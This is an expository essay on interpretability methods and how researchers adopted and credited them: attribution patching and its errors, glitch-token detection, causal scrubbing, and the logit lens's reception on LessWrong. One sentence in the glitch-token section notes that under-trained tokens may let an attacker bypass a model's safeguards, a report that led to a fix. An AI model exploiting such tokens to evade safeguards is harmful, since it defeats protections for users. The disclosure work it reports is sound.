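Research on the method continued after the negative results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites studies that use autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, improve document retrieval and steer models towards refusing requests. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain individual features through the model's weights. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to how autoencoders are trained and still cites the 2022 forum report directly. The paper also cites work arguing that transcoders, a related kind of network, are better for interpretability. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a component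 such as an MLP does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a state.

Researchers have also returned to the interim report's original question of whether autoencoders find the true features in data where those features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an ICML paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The simpler autoencoder in the 2022 interim report had recovered nearly all the true features in its own artificial data, so success must depend heavily on how the data are made. Sharkey and colleagues had listed low superposition, with only two features per dimension, as one way their data might differ from a real model.

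## Attribution patching, glitch tokens and causal scrubbing

Activation patching can show whether a neuron, attention head or autoencoder feature affects a model's answer, but testing each one takes a separate run of the model. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed an approximation that needs far less computation in *Attribution Patching*, a post on his website about work he had begun at Anthropic, and it became a common tool. In February 2023, two researchers reported strange words that GPT-3 could not repeat, and others later built an automatic way to find such words. Causal scrubbing, a strict test of interpretations that Redwood Research posted in December 2022, was less widely adopted. It belongs here partly because covering only successes would be misleading about how posts fare.

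### Activation patching and a cheaper estimate

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's example tests how GPT-2 small tracks names. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should be completed with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its clean version. The researcher then measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If replacing one attention head's output raises this difference a lot, the head carries information about who gave the bag.

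*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the other names for activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) calls it a standard technique but finds little agreement on how to apply it.

The direction of the patch is one choice that affects which heads look important. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer on their own. Patching either head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, so each head looks important. Patching either head's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, so neither head looks important. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

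Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement without making it:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂m/∂a

Here a_clean and a_corrupt are the values of one activation in the two runs, and m is the measure, in this case the difference between the two logits. The gradient ∂m/∂a, taken in the corrupted run, is the rate at which m changes with each entry of the activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a head's output is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted one, the difference is (2, −1). With a gradient of (0.4, −0.1), the estimated effect is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so patching this head should raise the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John" by about 0.9.

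GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Activation patching needs one forward pass for each head, plus one to store the clean activations. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all 144, because a single backward pass computes every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes instead of 145. The speedup grows when each head is patched separately at each token position. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for GPT2-XL and a 100-token prompt.

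*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had used formulas similar to attribution patching since 2016 to choose which parts of a network to delete. Nanda applied the idea to the difference between two matched prompts and presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate between the two activations, which is more plausible for small changes. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but bad for the first MLP and for whole residual stream states. Replacing a whole state is a large change, and the normalisation that follows makes its effect less linear.

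Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the formula to score the connections between components. They kept the highest-scoring connections as a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a task, and compared the results with circuits that earlier researchers had identified for three tasks. For two of the tasks, attribution patching matched the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated method that makes real patches and needs far more runs.

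The individual estimates were much less accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues suggest that the formula makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope mostly reflects scatter, because an ordinary best-fit line with an R² of 0.27 would have a slope of about 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had the same spread. The evidence of exaggeration is better for a few outlying connections, where the researchers changed the activation gradually and saw the effect level off.

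Poor estimates may have been good enough because finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is limited evidence. Running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept improved the results further. The researchers could not use KL divergence from the model's original output as the measure. It is zero before any patch and can't go below zero, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate would be zero too.

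Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the formula misses, using Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two main causes. The first is saturated attention. An attention head scores each position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector, then uses softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. If one of two positions scores 8 points higher than the other, it gets 99.97% of the weight. If a patch makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 50%, but the formula predicts a fall of only 0.3 percentage points because it uses the slope at the starting point, where the softmax curve is almost flat.

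The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its real effect is 1. If the formula overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, recalculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, and the corrected version did better still. They recommend using the corrected version to select the top candidates, then checking those with real patches. The check can identify components whose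 effects were overestimated, but not those that were wrongly excluded. They tested how well the methods rank components, not whether the sizes of the estimates are accurate.

Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the size of attribution patching's errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest real effects was between about 7% and 69% of the range of real effects.

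They trace most of the error to nonlinear steps after the patched component and propose adding a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. For example, if m = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the real effect is 8. The gradient at the start is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 · 2 = 4, and the new term adds the missing ½ · 2 · 2² = 4. For large changes, they split the change into several steps and correct each one.

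| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction nearly solves the problem for names in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with factual questions, where the errors are largest. In the factual tests, the researchers corrupted the prompt with a random token, which may change the activations too much for a few steps to approximate.

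The size of the new term relative to the original estimate can also be used to flag estimates that may be unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the flag is better for choosing what to recheck than for discarding results. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. It was flagged, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

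Despite these errors, Zhang and Wang call attribution patching "a standard localization primitive" and cite its use in automated circuit discovery and in tracing sparse autoencoder features. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also presents it as an established method. Large errors are tolerable because the estimates take little compute and users can check the most important ones with real patches.

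### How a search for prompts exposed glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, wanted to generate prompts that would make a model produce a chosen word. Their method used gradient descent on token embeddings, so they also studied how these were arranged. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token closest to its centre.

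The same irrelevant strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, not the closest to zero, as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. In the model GPT-J, "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest to the average.

This position can explain why one token turned up for many groups. Suppose the words in a group lie in different directions from its centre, each 5 units away, and the centre is 3 units from the overall average. A token at the overall average is then closer to the centre than any word in the group. The same token can be the closest one to many centres, although k-means assigns it to only one group.

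When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with "distribute". They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. This left a few thousand suspects, which they narrowed to 374 by asking ChatGPT to repeat them in lists of 50. About 241 were merely awkward fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The others led to evasions, unrelated words or insults. The researchers wrote that their final list of 141 strange tokens was not meant to be definitive.

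Rumbelow and Watkins offered under-training as a "possible, partial explanation". OpenAI had built the list of tokens from scraped web text using byte-pair encoding. This method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text into longer tokens, so a string that is common in the scraped text can get its own token. Many of the strange tokens looked like usernames, fragments of online shops' code or logs from games. If OpenAI left such pages out of the models' training data, the models would have had little chance to learn what the tokens meant. They had no good argument for why such tokens should lie near the overall average, and they couldn't check OpenAI's training data.

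### An automatic detector

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow and produces many false alarms. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) first look for signs of under-training in the weights. The sign they use depends on whether the model has one matrix for both input and output.

If the matrices are separate, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, except that any weight decay shrinks it. An unused token's input embedding therefore stays small or shrinks towards zero, so the detector ranks tokens by the length of their input embeddings.

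If the model shares one matrix, as GPT-2 does, every training step changes every row. An unused token is never the right answer, so each step pushes its row away from the model's current state in order to lower its score. All unused tokens get almost the same push and end up pointing in a similar direction. The detector takes some tokens that are known to be unused, averages their rows to get a vector u, and calculates

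indicator_i = 1 − cos(row i of W_U, u)

A value near zero means that token i points the same way as the known unused tokens. This also helps explain why, in the 2023 observations of GPT-2, the strange tokens clustered together and did not lie closest to zero.

In both cases, Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one, using text that makes it very likely to repeat ordinary tokens. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

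| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Some confirmed tokens are placeholders the developers deliberately left unused, so a high count doesn't always mean a mistake. For Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B, most of the tested tokens failed, which suggests the 2% limit missed others.

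The limit worked well on OLMo, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. Prompting it with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and the top 2% contained 175 of them. The indicators also correlated closely with how often each token had appeared in training, which is direct evidence for under-training that Rumbelow and Watkins lacked.

Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokens but different training data, and it has about three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokens from the same dataset they used to train it, and it has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokens as GPT-NeoX 20B but different training data, and it has more than 17 times as many confirmed tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but Land and Bartolo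 did not confirm it in GPT-2.

Unused tokens take up space in the vocabulary, and an attacker may be able to use them to bypass a model's safeguards. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that ordinary text could never produce, and Google's Gemma team released a fix for some of these after receiving their report.

### How causal scrubbing tests an interpretation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests whether a researcher's existing explanation accounts for a model's behaviour. Such an explanation implies that replacing certain activations with those from other inputs should not make the model perform worse. Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements together and measures how much worse the model performs.

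An invented model reads short reviews, such as "The soup was very good", and judges whether they are positive. Half the reviews contain "good" and half contain "bad". In each half, 90% contain "very" and 10% contain "not". Component A processes the adjective and component B the word before it. The model gives the correct judgement a probability of 90% on every review, including those with "not good" and "not bad", so its average loss is −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

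Suppose a researcher claims that A carries only the adjective and that B is irrelevant. To test this on "The soup was very good":

1. Replace A's activation with the one from a random review that also says "good", such as "The bread was very good".
2. Replace B's activation with the one from any random review, which may say "very" or "not".
3. Let the rest of the model run and measure the loss against the original review's label.
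4. Repeat this for many reviews and average the losses.

The new B activation has a different word from the original in 18% of cases (2 · 0.9 · 0.1). The model then assigns the correct judgement a probability of only 10%, and the loss is 3.32 bits. In the other 82% of cases the loss is 0.15 bits, so the average loss is 0.82 · 0.15 + 0.18 · 3.32, or about 0.72 bits.

To put this on a scale, Redwood Research compares it with the loss when the model's outputs are matched with labels at random:

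recovered loss = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is 1.74 bits here, so the score is (1.74 − 0.72) / (1.74 − 0.15), or 64%. The researcher should then look for what the explanation missed. If the revised claim is that B carries the choice between "very" and "not", step 2 draws only on reviews with the same word as the original. The loss then stays at 0.15 bits, and the score rises to 100%.

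Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than patching one component at a time. Nanda notes that GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when someone disables another head, so a single patch can make an important head look useless. Causal scrubbing replaces everything that is irrelevant under the proposed explanation, including any backups. The Redwood team applied it to bracket matching and to induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text.

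The score can still be misleading. The first explanation was wrong about every review containing "not", but it still scored 64% because such reviews were rare. A wrong explanation can even score 100%. Suppose the model is 99% sure of its judgements about soup but only 70% sure about bread, and A carries this difference. Exchanging A's activations between the two foods changes individual predictions but leaves the average loss the same. In a commentary, ronakrm raises a similar concern about errors that cancel out and asks how anyone should interpret a single number.

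### Why fewer researchers adopted it

Part of the reason was probably the amount of work involved. In the example, each test takes three runs of the model, one for each source of replacement activations and one for the combined result. More detailed explanations need more sources, and the researcher has to average over many inputs. The human effort is greater still. Attribution patching can rank every head using two prompts and a measure, whereas causal scrubbing needs a precise account of which component carries which information, which researchers seldom have for a large model. It suits the end of a project, and many projects stop earlier. Nanda himself recommended it for checking hypotheses that attribution patching had suggested.

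Causal abstraction, an academic alternative, dates from 2020. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes the same substitution in both. In the review example, the algorithm has a variable for "very" or "not". Changing it from "very" to "not" in a review that contains "good" should turn the judgement negative, and the researcher checks whether changing B's activation does the same in the model. Causal abstraction tests the changes predicted by an explanation, while causal scrubbing tests the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right. An explanation that ignored "not" would fail the causal abstraction test whenever the researcher chose reviews that differed in that word, however rare it was.

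Causal abstraction also needs a precise hypothesis, so that requirement can't explain why researchers would prefer it to causal scrubbing. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls having to choose which hypotheses to test a clear limitation, since the wrong choice can miss the structure that is there. But causal abstraction appeared two years before causal scrubbing and had a series of academic papers behind it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out its theory in a refereed journal article, *Causal Abstraction*, which treats causal scrubbing as one of many methods that the framework can describe. They submitted the article in January 2023, a month after Redwood Research's post.

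Kramár and colleagues cite the causal scrubbing post for their choice to start from an unmodified run and replace activations with those from another prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) has a similar aim to causal scrubbing but uses statistical tests, including one for whether a proposed circuit contains unnecessary parts. The documentation task's circuit passed that test. Removing 20% of the connections from two other published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

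## How quickly the results were noticed

Causal scrubbing and the interim report on sparse autoencoders both appeared in December 2022, but only the autoencoders came into wide use. To compare cases like these, one can start the clock at the first public post and measure three lags:

- The paper lag ends with the first formal paper that shares an author with the post.
- The use lag ends with the first known use by people outside the original project.
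- The tool lag ends with the first known course, library or public set of trained models from someone other than the post's authors.

The tool lag for sparse autoencoders is 14 months, counted to a February 2024 forum post that released autoencoders for every residual stream layer of GPT-2 small. The table includes the Jacobian lens for comparison, although it first appeared in Anthropic's web journal. Where only the year of a work is known, the lag is a range. "Not traced" means that finding the date would take a systematic search of papers, software or syllabuses, so it isn't evidence that nothing exists.

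| Method | Posted | Paper lag | Use lag | Tool lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 31 August 2020 | Not traced | 31 months: Belrose and colleagues, March 2023 | 3 to 4 years: Goswami and Bompilwar's course chapter, 2024 |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | 9 months: Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | 13 to 24 months: Chanin and colleagues, 2024 | 14 months: autoencoders for GPT-2 small, February 2024 |
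| Causal scrubbing | December 2022 | Not traced | Full use not traced; Kramár and colleagues cite it in 2024 | Not traced |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | Not traced | 11 to 22 months: Land and Bartolo, 2024 | Not traced |
| Attribution patching | 2023 | Under 2 years: Kramár and colleagues, 2024 | Under 1 year: Syed and colleagues, 2023 | Not traced |
| Activation addition | 13 May 2023 | 3 months: Turner and colleagues, August 2023 | 7 to 20 months: Tan and colleagues, 2024 | 7 to 20 months: Loftus and colleagues' course chapter, 2024 |
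| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | Not traced | About 3 months at most: several papers, 2026 | About 3 months at most: lenses on Neuronpedia, 2026 |

The use and tool lags are upper limits, since an earlier use may exist. For the logit lens, three earlier works from 2021 or 2022 that relate internal vectors to token scores are worth checking: Jay Alammar's visualisations of hidden states, Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Geva and colleagues' study of MLP vectors. If one of them used the post's method, the lag could be more than a year shorter.

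The use lag also depends on who counts as an outsider. A replication of the autoencoder result appeared in June 2023, six months after the interim report, but it led to a paper that Sharkey supervised. Anthropic's autoencoder study came out in October 2023, but the company had developed its project in parallel. Counting either as outside use would give a lag of six or ten months instead of one to two years. Author lists also leave out informal advice, so even the clearer cases may involve some contact with the original authors.

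The lags seem to shrink over time, from 31 months for the logit lens to about three for the Jacobian lens. Part of this pattern would appear even if methods were not being noticed any faster, because the table can only include recent methods that caught on quickly. A method posted in July 2026 that takes 31 months to catch on, for example, won't do so until February 2029.

### Links to the logit lens by year

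LessWrong readers liked the logit lens post, which ranks 18th by karma in a later list of the site's 2020 posts. Its 227 points may include votes cast long after publication. One commenter saw hints in the plots that a large GPT-2 model partly loses information about a token and later recovers it, as models trained to fill in blanks do, and wrote that "there's a paper in here" if this wasn't already known.

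It took longer for other posts to build on it. The page for *interpreting GPT* lists the later posts and comments that link to it. A hand count of the posts alone, made for this comparison, gives 64 up to late July 2026:

| Year | Posts linking to *interpreting GPT* |
|---|---|
| 2020, from 31 August | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026, to 23 July | 8 |

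The first link came within two weeks, in a post about OpenAI's work on summarising text. The next two came in January and May 2021, and then no post linked to the lens until January 2022. The list doesn't give authors' names, so some of the links may be nostalgebraist's own. The figure for 2022 counts one reading list twice, because its author published a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site.

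A link is much weaker evidence than use. Of the 64 linking posts, only two mention the logit lens in their titles, *Progress Report 4: logit lens redux* (April 2022) and *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (March 2024). Four others are a review of the year's posts and three versions of the same reading list. The linking post with the most karma (337) is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, so the count includes links from critics.

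The count can also miss some uses. Once a method is familiar, people may name it without linking to its source, or link to the tuned lens paper instead. So although the figures have been roughly level since 2023, actual use could have grown, held steady or fallen.

Academic citations would be a better measure of how often papers used the logit lens, but reliable yearly counts are hard to find. A commenter on the logit lens post guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for figures, but nobody in the thread supplied any. A count would have to allow for references that give the post's author, title and date in different ways, and for papers that mention the lens without a reference.

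### The lens in the LessWrong 2020 Review

LessWrong members could formally recognise the logit lens in the site's Annual Review, about 16 months after the post. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, members nominated 400 posts, and 121 received at least one review. In the final round, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, about 24 per reviewed post.

The logit lens post got enough preliminary votes to pass the first stage of the 2020 review. *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 overview of the posts that passed, describes it in one short sentence: "nostalgebraist built a lens to interpret GPT." The post needed a written review to advance. An update in *2020 review the discussion phase* made this rule more prominent while members were still reviewing, and the site let them sort posts by whether they needed a review.

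The lens almost certainly went no further. LessWrong's list of posts by karma includes each post's review count, and it shows none for the lens. None of the reviews in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews 2020* seems to be about it either. Reviewers did pay attention to work on understanding neural networks, since one review calls the research linked in another post the most important such work at the time. If the lens had no review, members couldn't vote on it in the final round, and it couldn't join the winning posts that, according to *2020 Review*, the site would collect as the Best of LessWrong.

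The logit lens post lacked the review it needed, so voters never had the chance to compare it with the other posts or reject it. This was common. Of the 50 posts with the most karma, 16 show no review, including *Are we in an AI overhang?* Any member could have reviewed the logit lens post, including its author, nostalgebraist, who won a $100 prize for reviewing that year.

Timing probably mattered too, because the Review came too early for members to see that the lens would become a standard tool. Only three of the 64 linking posts existed by the end of 2021, so members who looked for signs that others were building on the lens would have found few.

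### Shared code and ease of use

Ease of use could explain why researchers adopted attribution patching more widely than causal scrubbing, which was harder to use. It doesn't explain why the logit lens caught on slowly, since the logit lens was easier than either and came with a working notebook. If ease of use and shared code were enough, links to the logit lens post should have risen in 2021.

Shared code wasn't essential for autoencoders either. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but other researchers wrote their own within six months. Sharing can still speed up adoption. Neuronpedia hosts ready-made Jacobian lenses for popular open models, which saves researchers thousands or even millions of backward passes. That probably helped several groups publish with the method within about three months. But the Jacobian lens also came from a famous laboratory, and prominent researchers wrote invited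 commentaries on it, so it's unclear how much the code contributed.

### Open models

Applying the lens requires access to a model's weights. In the comments on *interpreting GPT*, readers discussed another experiment that needs the weights, and one noted that only OpenAI could run it on GPT-3. Another reader suggested starting with the smallest GPT-2 model, partly because GPT-3 would need so much memory.

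GPT-2 was already available, though, and researchers still had plenty to study in it. Three of the linking posts from 2023 and 2024 have GPT-2 in their titles. A shortage of open models therefore can't be the main reason so few people followed up the lens in 2021, unless researchers thought GPT-2 was too old or too small to be worth the effort.

New open models could also make the lens less attractive, since it worked badly on some of them. Someone who tried it on GPT-Neo in 2021 might have decided that it was peculiar to GPT-2. People had more chances to use it as later models came out. On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, a forum post about decoding that model's intermediate states linked to the 2020 post.

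### The growth of the field

More interpretability researchers means more potential users of any given method, and some of those researchers were also working to recruit others. In February 2023, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field and was about to join DeepMind. The announcement of that episode, the three versions of the reading list and a January 2023 list of open problems all link to the lens. Newcomers who used such material would have come across the lens early, whatever they thought of LessWrong.

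Growth in the field after 2022 can't explain why links rose from 2 in 2021 to 11 in 2022. All 11 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The field may have started growing earlier on the forums, or a few enthusiasts may have caused the rise, since five of the 11 links date from October and November 2022.

Links to the logit lens stayed between 13 and 16 a year after 2022, although growth would also lead us to expect more every year. To find out whether the lens was becoming more or less popular, one would have to divide the links by the number of interpretability posts published each year. If the number of posts doubled while links stayed level, the share of posts linking to the lens halved.

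### Forum or paper

Many academic researchers don't read LessWrong, and some may hesitate to cite a pseudonymous post. If venue mattered a lot, a formal paper on the logit lens should increase its use. The tuned lens preprint of March 2023 provides a rough test, because it describes the logit lens in detail and credits nostalgebraist.

In the 12 months before March 2023, when the tuned lens preprint appeared, 13 forum posts linked to *interpreting GPT*, compared with 15 in the 12 months after that month. The preprint made little visible difference on the forums, but forum links don't measure its effect on academic readers, whom a preprint is more likely to reach. Comparing citations in papers would be more informative, although citations to the post might fall even if use of the logit lens rose, because academics could cite the preprint instead.

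The other cases don't isolate the effect of venue. Turner's team released a preprint on activation addition within three months of the post, and researchers from other groups were testing a closely related method by 2024. But the post had attracted attention before the preprint came out, and interest in controlling chat models was growing at the same time. For autoencoders, the preprint and Anthropic's much more detailed study appeared about three weeks apart, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

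### Why rising citations don't settle the question

The number of citations in a year is a product:

citations = (papers in the field) × (share of papers that cite the method)

A rise in citations doesn't by itself show that a method has become more popular among researchers, because the field may have grown. Suppose a field publishes 50 papers one year and 400 a few years later, and 10% of them cite the method in both years. Citations rise from 5 to 40, although the method is no more popular. They would rise by the same amount if the field grew only to 200 papers and better software doubled the share citing the method to 20%.

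Knowing the size of the field would give a method's share of it, but that share could rise for several reasons. Between 2020 and 2026, open models improved, libraries made experiments easier, and more forum results became papers. All these changes would raise the share over roughly the same years, so a rising curve for a single method can't show how much each contributed.

Comparing methods that appeared at the same time can rule out some explanations for their spread. Sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing both began as forum posts in December 2022, so date, initial venue, field size and the available open models can't explain why autoencoders spread further. Ease of use isn't an obvious explanation either, since training an autoencoder can require billions of activation vectors, although it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance. Autoencoders also offered the prospect of a list of a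 model's features, which many researchers wanted, and large laboratories soon invested in them. Choosing among the remaining explanations would require many more such comparisons.

### Results that nobody remembers

The table lists only methods that people still talk about. Even causal scrubbing, the least successful, is well known enough for a journal article to discuss it. The table therefore can't show how often methods are forgotten.

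Suppose forum authors posted 20 valuable methods. Someone who looks back at the famous ones will find only successes, whether researchers noticed all 20 or noticed five and overlooked the other 75%.

Members nominated 400 posts for the Review but left 279 without a review, and some overlooked results may be among those 279. The logit lens was almost certainly one of them, but that doesn't show how many of the others had lasting value. The group also excludes any overlooked posts that nobody nominated.

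Formal papers can be overlooked too. Kao and colleagues' earlier work on BERT, for example, was overlooked when nostalgebraist wrote the logit lens post. A fair study would therefore have to measure how often both good papers and good posts go unnoticed.

Such a study could start with every LessWrong and Alignment Forum post from 2020 to 2023 that reports an original interpretability experiment or method. The researchers would draw a random sample that included posts with little karma, and match each post with a preprint on a similar subject from the same month. Judges would rate the results without seeing the author, venue, karma or citations, and someone would rerun the most promising experiments. Rerunning experiments matters because researchers who treated later popularity as proof of value could never find a valuable result that had been missed.

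The researchers would follow every result for the same length of time, say three years, and record when outsiders first used it. A result that nobody had used by then would stay in the data as "not used within three years". They would also record whether the authors had shared code, which models the method worked on and when a formal version appeared, so that they could compare otherwise similar results. They would search separately for later reinventions, because if a second team publishes the same idea without knowing about the first, the idea was probably worth noticing earlier.

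The sample would have to be large. If judges rated 50 posts as valuable and outsiders had missed 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 9% to 31%. With 200 valuable posts, it would narrow to about 14% to 26%. If only one post in ten were valuable, the judges would have to read 500 posts to find 50 valuable ones and 2,000 to find 200, plus the matching preprints.

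## Who was credited, and what formal papers added

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 credit the logit lens to "nostalgebraist, 2020", using the author's pseudonym. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research into how language models work internally, does the same. It cites the post alongside two academic papers, by Geva and colleagues (2022) and Chuang and colleagues (2024), so only the dates show that the post came first.

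Teachers have credited the logit lens less consistently. In their course chapter, Goswami and Bompilwar credit the tuned lens to Belrose and colleagues but the logit lens to "an anonymous blog post". In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give ordinary citations to the tuned lens and a 2025 reimplementation of the logit lens, but they cite the original post in a footnote with a link and no author.

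The logit lens post is pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Its author used the name nostalgebraist for both the post and the replies in its comments, so readers can credit that name. The pseudonym may still disadvantage its owner, because an employer who looks up a job applicant's citations won't find citations of the post unless the applicant reveals the connection.

The textbook's chapter on interpretability also covers three other methods that first appeared as posts:

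| Method | First post | Credit in the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nostalgebraist, 2020 | Footnote with a link, no author |
| Causal scrubbing | Redwood Research, 2022 | Full citation of the post |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sharkey and colleagues, 2022 | Full citations of Bricken and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues |
| Attribution patching | Nanda, 2023 | Full citation of Syed and colleagues |

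Van Duijn and colleagues cite the forum post on causal scrubbing in full, so they don't exclude all forum posts. Its writers used their own names, which may have made it easier to cite, although Nanda also used his own name for his post on attribution patching. For that method, they cite only a later paper that tested it, and a student would have to follow that paper's references to find Nanda's post.

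The textbook cites the tuned lens in full but describes it incorrectly. The tuned lens keeps W_U, whereas the textbook says it replaces W_U with a trained map straight to the token scores.

Gupta and colleagues' paper, the textbook and the course chapter all discuss the tuned lens, and all three also refer to the post. This very small check gives no sign that the tuned lens paper has taken over the post's citations, as Syed and colleagues' paper did for attribution patching in the textbook. But the three works were not chosen at random, and three is far too few to estimate a rate. Even if only half of all works that discuss the tuned lens mentioned the post, all three works in a random sample would mention it one time in eight.

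### Whether Kao and colleagues came first

At the top of *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist presents the lens as an observation "which I have not seen made elsewhere". A reader later wrote in the comments that a paper had invented essentially the same technique a few months earlier, and asked people who cite the post to consider citing the paper too. The paper was by Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*

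BERT is trained to restore hidden tokens, and its output layer turns the final state at each position into a token. In the February 2021 version of their paper, Kao and colleagues applied this output layer to the states from every layer, without further training. They used sentences with no hidden tokens and counted how often the decoded token matched the input token. On film reviews, more than 80% of tokens matched at the intermediate layers of most models, but not in BERT-large or at the starting embeddings. For an input beginning "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix", decoding layer 3 gave "it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix".

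The commenter was right about the procedure. Both methods send an intermediate state straight to the model's own output layer and train nothing, although BERT's output layer includes a hidden layer, so it does slightly more than normalise and multiply by W_U. The two methods found quite different things because the two models perform different tasks.

When no tokens are masked, BERT's natural output at each position is the token already there, while GPT-2 has to predict the next one. At the last position of "The Colosseum is in the city of", Kao and colleagues' BERT readout succeeds if it returns "of". Belrose and colleagues counted it as a failure when the logit lens returned the input token on BLOOM and OPT-125M. The BERT result is evidence that a token's identity survives through the layers in a form that the output layer can read. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the input token faded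 quickly and that the layers held guesses about the next word.

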